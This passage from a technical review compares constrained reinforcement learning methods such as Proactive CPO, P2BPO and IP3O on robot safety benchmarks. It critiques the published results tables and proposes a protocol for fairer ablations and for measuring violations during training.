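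### Testing the trained policies on new seeds

Yang and colleagues also tested the trained speed policies with ten new random seeds, averaging ten episodes for each. They describe this as a test of generalisation. A new seed changes the random starting conditions, but the robot, the speed threshold and the task stay the same, so the test mainly measures the policy's cost again.

The measurement is useful because Proactive CPO's cost was higher than at the end of training on every robot.

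| Robot | Limit | Cost at the end of training | Cost with new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239.5 | 252.5 ± 5.2 |
| Walker | 333 | 313.3 | 331.7 ± 3.7 |
| Ant | 465 | 448.5 | 465.9 ± 8.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 431.8 | 443.4 ± 1.2 |

On Hopper and Ant, the average is slightly over the limit. Both intervals include the limit, so the test doesn't establish a violation, but most of the slack is gone. Returns also rose by 5% to 8% on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah. One possible cause is that the test used each policy's most typical action instead of sampling actions at random, as in training. A robot often runs better without that randomness, and a faster robot breaks a speed limit more often. A designer should therefore measure the slack with the policy choosing actions the way it will in use.

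The intervals in this test are also surprisingly narrow. TRPO-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah is 2,971 ± 20 here, compared with 3,303 ± 1,634 across the training runs, and its cost is 222 instead of 515. This suggests that the test used a single trained policy per method. If so, the result depends heavily on the choice of policy, and the narrow interval doesn't measure how reliably the method trains.

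The preprint gives Proactive CPO's return on Walker as 34,011.1, which is clearly a misprint because it is about ten times the other methods' returns. If the intended figure was 3,401.1, TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return on this robot, 3,445.9, at a cost of 272.7.

### The discounting puzzle

The preprint's pseudocode discounts costs by a factor of 0.99, which keeps the total at or below 100. The limits on the speed tasks are much higher, ranging from 250 to 465.

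If the program compared these numbers directly, the slack on Hopper could never fall below 150. The barrier's slope at τ = 20 would be at most 1/(20 × 150), or about 0.0003. Proactive CPO would be close to an unconstrained learner, and its cost would probably end near 500, since the limit is half the unconstrained cost. The multiplier in TRPO-Lagrangian would also stay at 0 throughout training. The published costs make it very unlikely that the program compared the numbers directly.

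It may use the undiscounted total cost for the current policy but discounted cost advantages to predict how an update changes that cost. Suppose an update makes the robot exceed the speed limit on one more step in every hundred. Over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted cost rises by 10, but the discounted cost rises by only 1, so the barrier would respond to a tenth of the real change. A reimplementation that used undiscounted costs for both would have a barrier about ten times as strong at the same τ and leave about ten times as much slack.

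The public code should settle the question. The quickest check is to log the cost and limit it passes to the barrier during the first few hundred updates. If the cost ever exceeds 100, it isn't a discounted total. The factor that multiplies the cost advantage then needs a separate check.

### Tests of the other smooth penalties

Dey and colleagues give a fuller table for P2BPO, the softplus penalty. They trained each method on eight tasks for 15 million steps (500 epochs of 30,000), with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds, and tested the policies over 128 episodes. They kept each algorithm's settings the same on all tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues tuned their bonus for each task. Each cell below gives the return followed by the cost.

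| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | APPO | IPO | P3O | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 983 / 2.4 | 969 / 2.3 | 975 / 5.4 | 1,175 / 54 | 797 / 10 | 992 / 4.4 |
| Humanoid Run | 1,496 / 0 | 4,412 / 0 | 3,942 / 0 | 4,210 / 0 | 2,562 / 0 | 4,632 / 0 |
| Ball Circle | 675 / 17 | 706 / 25 | 701 / 25 | 734 / 32 | 575 / 22 | 728 / 25 |
| Car Circle | 1,223 / 22 | 1,262 / 27 | 1,224 / 29 | 1,276 / 41 | 527 / 17 | 1,275 / 25 |
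| Point Goal | 15 / 20 | 8.4 / 34 | 6.4 / 25 | 22 / 37 | 6.2 / 28 | 12 / 27 |
| Car Goal | 14 / 21 | 5.3 / 26 | 4.3 / 21 | 24 / 42 | 10 / 19 | 15 / 22 |
| Point Button | 4.2 / 26 | 0.7 / 23 | 1.2 / 23 | 12 / 77 | 1.1 / 17 | 3.8 / 24 |
| Car Button | 0.7 / 41 | −1.0 / 39 | −0.6 / 32 | 6.6 / 143 | −1.9 / 23 | −0.2 / 24 |

Dey and colleagues conclude that P2BPO earned the best return among feasible methods on seven of the eight tasks. The table supports this if a method counts as feasible only when its average cost is at most 25. But with a strict cut-off, noise can determine which method ranks first. On Point Button, PPO-Lagrangian earned more than P2BPO, but its cost was 26 ± 2.8, one unit over the limit. P2BPO's cost was 24 ± 2.7, and the measurements can't reliably distinguish the two costs.

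P2BPO has one of its largest leads over PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid Run, but every method finished with a cost of 0, so the limit did not restrict any of the final policies. The returns may reflect how quickly each method learned, or how much its penalty held it back earlier in training, but they don't show which method makes the best use of a cost allowance.

The intervals in this table show variation among the 128 test episodes, so the ±0.1 on P2BPO's Ant Run return doesn't indicate what a fourth training run would achieve. P2BPO's 9-point lead over PPO-Lagrangian could easily be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method.

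#### Tests of IP3O

Hazra and colleagues tested their CELU penalty in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They used a limit of 25 and took their baselines, including IPO and a PID Lagrangian method, from the OmniSafe library. The tasks came from three groups:

- speed limits for the Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer robots,
- navigation tasks in which an agent must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards,
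- tasks from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* in which a ball or a car moves near boundaries or around obstacles.

On the speed tasks, IP3O reportedly achieved better returns than the baselines that met the limit. FOCOPS and the projection method PCPO had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah but struggled to find a feasible policy. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, IP3O satisfied the constraints best, but its returns were slightly lower.

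The navigation results are harder to interpret. Hazra and colleagues write that IP3O consistently kept to the constraints better than the baselines, but a few sentences later that its policy frequently violated the constraints. In their summary plot, IP3O's violations are slightly above those of the best baseline. They present all these results as plots, so readers can't calculate the differences as precisely as they could from a table.

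The IP3O experiments used a different α for each group of tasks: 0.5 for speed, 0.1 for navigation and 1.0 for *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. α controls how much slack IP3O leaves, so it affects both return and violations. The comparison would be fairer if every baseline had an equivalent setting chosen for each group.

The IP3O experiments also include a test outside robotics, in MetaDrive, a driving simulator where several cars must cooperate without crashing or leaving the road. After 2,000 training episodes, IP3O earned about the same total reward as multi-agent versions of PPO and P3O. There was no Lagrangian baseline, and the discussion of results covers reward but not the crash rate. The test shows that IP3O can run with several agents, but it helps little in choosing between a barrier and a Lagrange multiplier.

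### When a method becomes someone else's baseline

Authors usually know their own method best and spend the most time tuning it, so its results in other people's papers are a useful check, although those people may have tuned it too little.

IPO's results vary the most between papers. Liu and colleagues found that IPO stayed well below a loose limit in their bomb-avoidance task. It exceeds the limit on three of four tasks in Yang and colleagues' tables and on seven of eight in Dey and colleagues'. Hazra and colleagues report low returns for IPO on the speed tasks and high returns with violations on the navigation tasks. These differences are too large to support conclusions about log barriers in general without checking which τ, cap and step size each paper used.

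P2BPO did best in its own paper, but its final cost was very high when Milosevic and colleagues used it as a baseline for C3PO. Both groups used a cost limit of 25, but different sets of tasks and training lengths.

The abstract of *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* reports that its method, EPO, outperforms the baselines in both return and constraint satisfaction, particularly on complex tasks. In Yang and colleagues' table, EPO satisfies every constraint but has the lowest return of the seven methods on Ant, at 2,975. The single pass over each batch may partly explain the low return.

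PID control's performance relative to a plain multiplier also varies. In *CSPO*'s experiments, PID control usually recovered faster. In Dey and colleagues' table, its return was almost three times the plain version's on Humanoid Run, but only about half on Point Goal, where its cost was also higher. A strong Lagrangian baseline should probably include both versions, each tuned on the task.

P3O's results are more consistent across papers. It had low returns and few violations in the C-TRPO experiments, and mostly low returns and costs near or under the limit in Dey and colleagues' table. Hazra and colleagues also report low returns for it on the speed tasks. The three groups were promoting different methods, so their agreement is better evidence than any one of their tables.

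Scores on tasks with the same name aren't always comparable across suites. A car circle task gives returns of about 20 in Safety-Gymnasium and about 1,200 in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), because the two suites calculate reward differently. Gronauer's baseline experiments don't examine safe exploration during training, although the suite can be used to study it. An evaluation that copied their design would miss the violations during training that a barrier is supposed to prevent.

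### A protocol for a fair test

A test of Proactive CPO needs at least four versions of the learner, all with the same network, batch size, trust region and number of passes over the data.

| Version | What enforces the limit | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Extended log barrier | Yes |
| Barrier only | Extended log barrier | No |
| Bonus only | PID Lagrangian penalty | Yes |
| Neither | PID Lagrangian penalty | No |

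Comparing "barrier only" with "neither" measures what the barrier adds to a good Lagrangian method. Comparing the full method with "barrier only" measures what the bonus adds, and "bonus only" shows whether the bonus works without a barrier. An unconstrained run is also useful, because if its cost is already under the limit, the task can't test how well a method handles the constraint.

#### Tuning every version equally

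Each version should get the same number of trial settings, for example 20. These trials can vary τ for the barrier versions, and the PID gains and the starting value of λ for the Lagrangian versions. A version with a bonus has more settings to choose, but it should still get only 20 trials. With more, it could do better because of the extra search rather than the bonus.

The designer chooses the best setting with one group of seeds and reports results from another. Every version also has to use the same selection rule, such as the highest return among settings whose average cost meets the limit. With three seeds per setting, the four versions need 240 tuning runs per task. If that takes too much compute, dropping some tasks is better than tuning only the new method.

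#### Measuring violations during training

A test of a barrier should report the cumulative violation for each run, which Yang and colleagues define in their theory as the sum of max(0, C(π) − d) over all updates. A barrier should have its largest advantage in preventing early violations, and final scores can't show whether it did. Yang and colleagues' result tables contain only final costs.

Noise can distort the raw sum of measured violations. Suppose that a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit and a batch of ten episodes has a standard error of 12.6, as in the earlier example. Half of the batches will appear to violate the limit, and the measured violation will average about 5 across all updates. Over 1,000 updates this adds up to 5,000, although the policy never broke the limit. For a policy with a slack of 10, the total would be about 1,500. The raw sum therefore favours methods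 that leave slack, even if neither method violated the constraint.

The remedy is to save policies at regular intervals and measure each one again with more episodes. Testing 50 saved policies for 100 episodes each takes 5 million steps, half of a 10-million-step training run. This lowers the standard error to 4 and the average false violation for a policy at the limit to about 1.6. Policies need to be saved more often early in training, because a short peak could otherwise fall between two saves.

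Besides recovery time and reward preservation, *CSPO* measures how often a learner violates the limit during training. Under a limit of 25, this violation frequency counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 250, so it should be reported with the cumulative sum. Recovery time is undefined for runs that never violate the limit, and averaging it over only the other runs would leave out a barrier's best runs.

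#### Judging the final policies

For each run, the designer measures the final policy's cost over enough fresh episodes to decide whether the policy is feasible. The report should include both the share of feasible runs and the average return among them, because either figure can mislead alone. Suppose one method has nine feasible runs out of ten with an average return of 3,500, and another has three out of ten with an average of 3,900. The second method isn't necessarily better, because its average covers only the three feasible runs, and a designer who trains it once has only a 30% chance of getting a usable policy.

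#### Using several limits

Yang and colleagues also trained Proactive CPO with limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of the unconstrained cost, and report that it met all of them. Dey and colleagues did the same for P2BPO on Car Circle with limits of 25, 50 and 100. Neither group describes baselines in these tests, so the tests show that each method adapts to the limit but not that it adapts better than a multiplier does.

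A new comparison on HalfCheetah could use limits of 25, 100, 225 and 450 to cover both the usual limit and the much looser ones in the Proactive CPO experiments. Plotting return against final cost for every version would distinguish better policies from those that only use a different share of the allowed cost. If the barrier learner finishes at a cost of 432 under a limit of 450, the fair comparison is with a Lagrangian learner given a limit of 432. The barrier has helped if its learner accumulates fewer violations during training and earns about the same return, at more than one limit.
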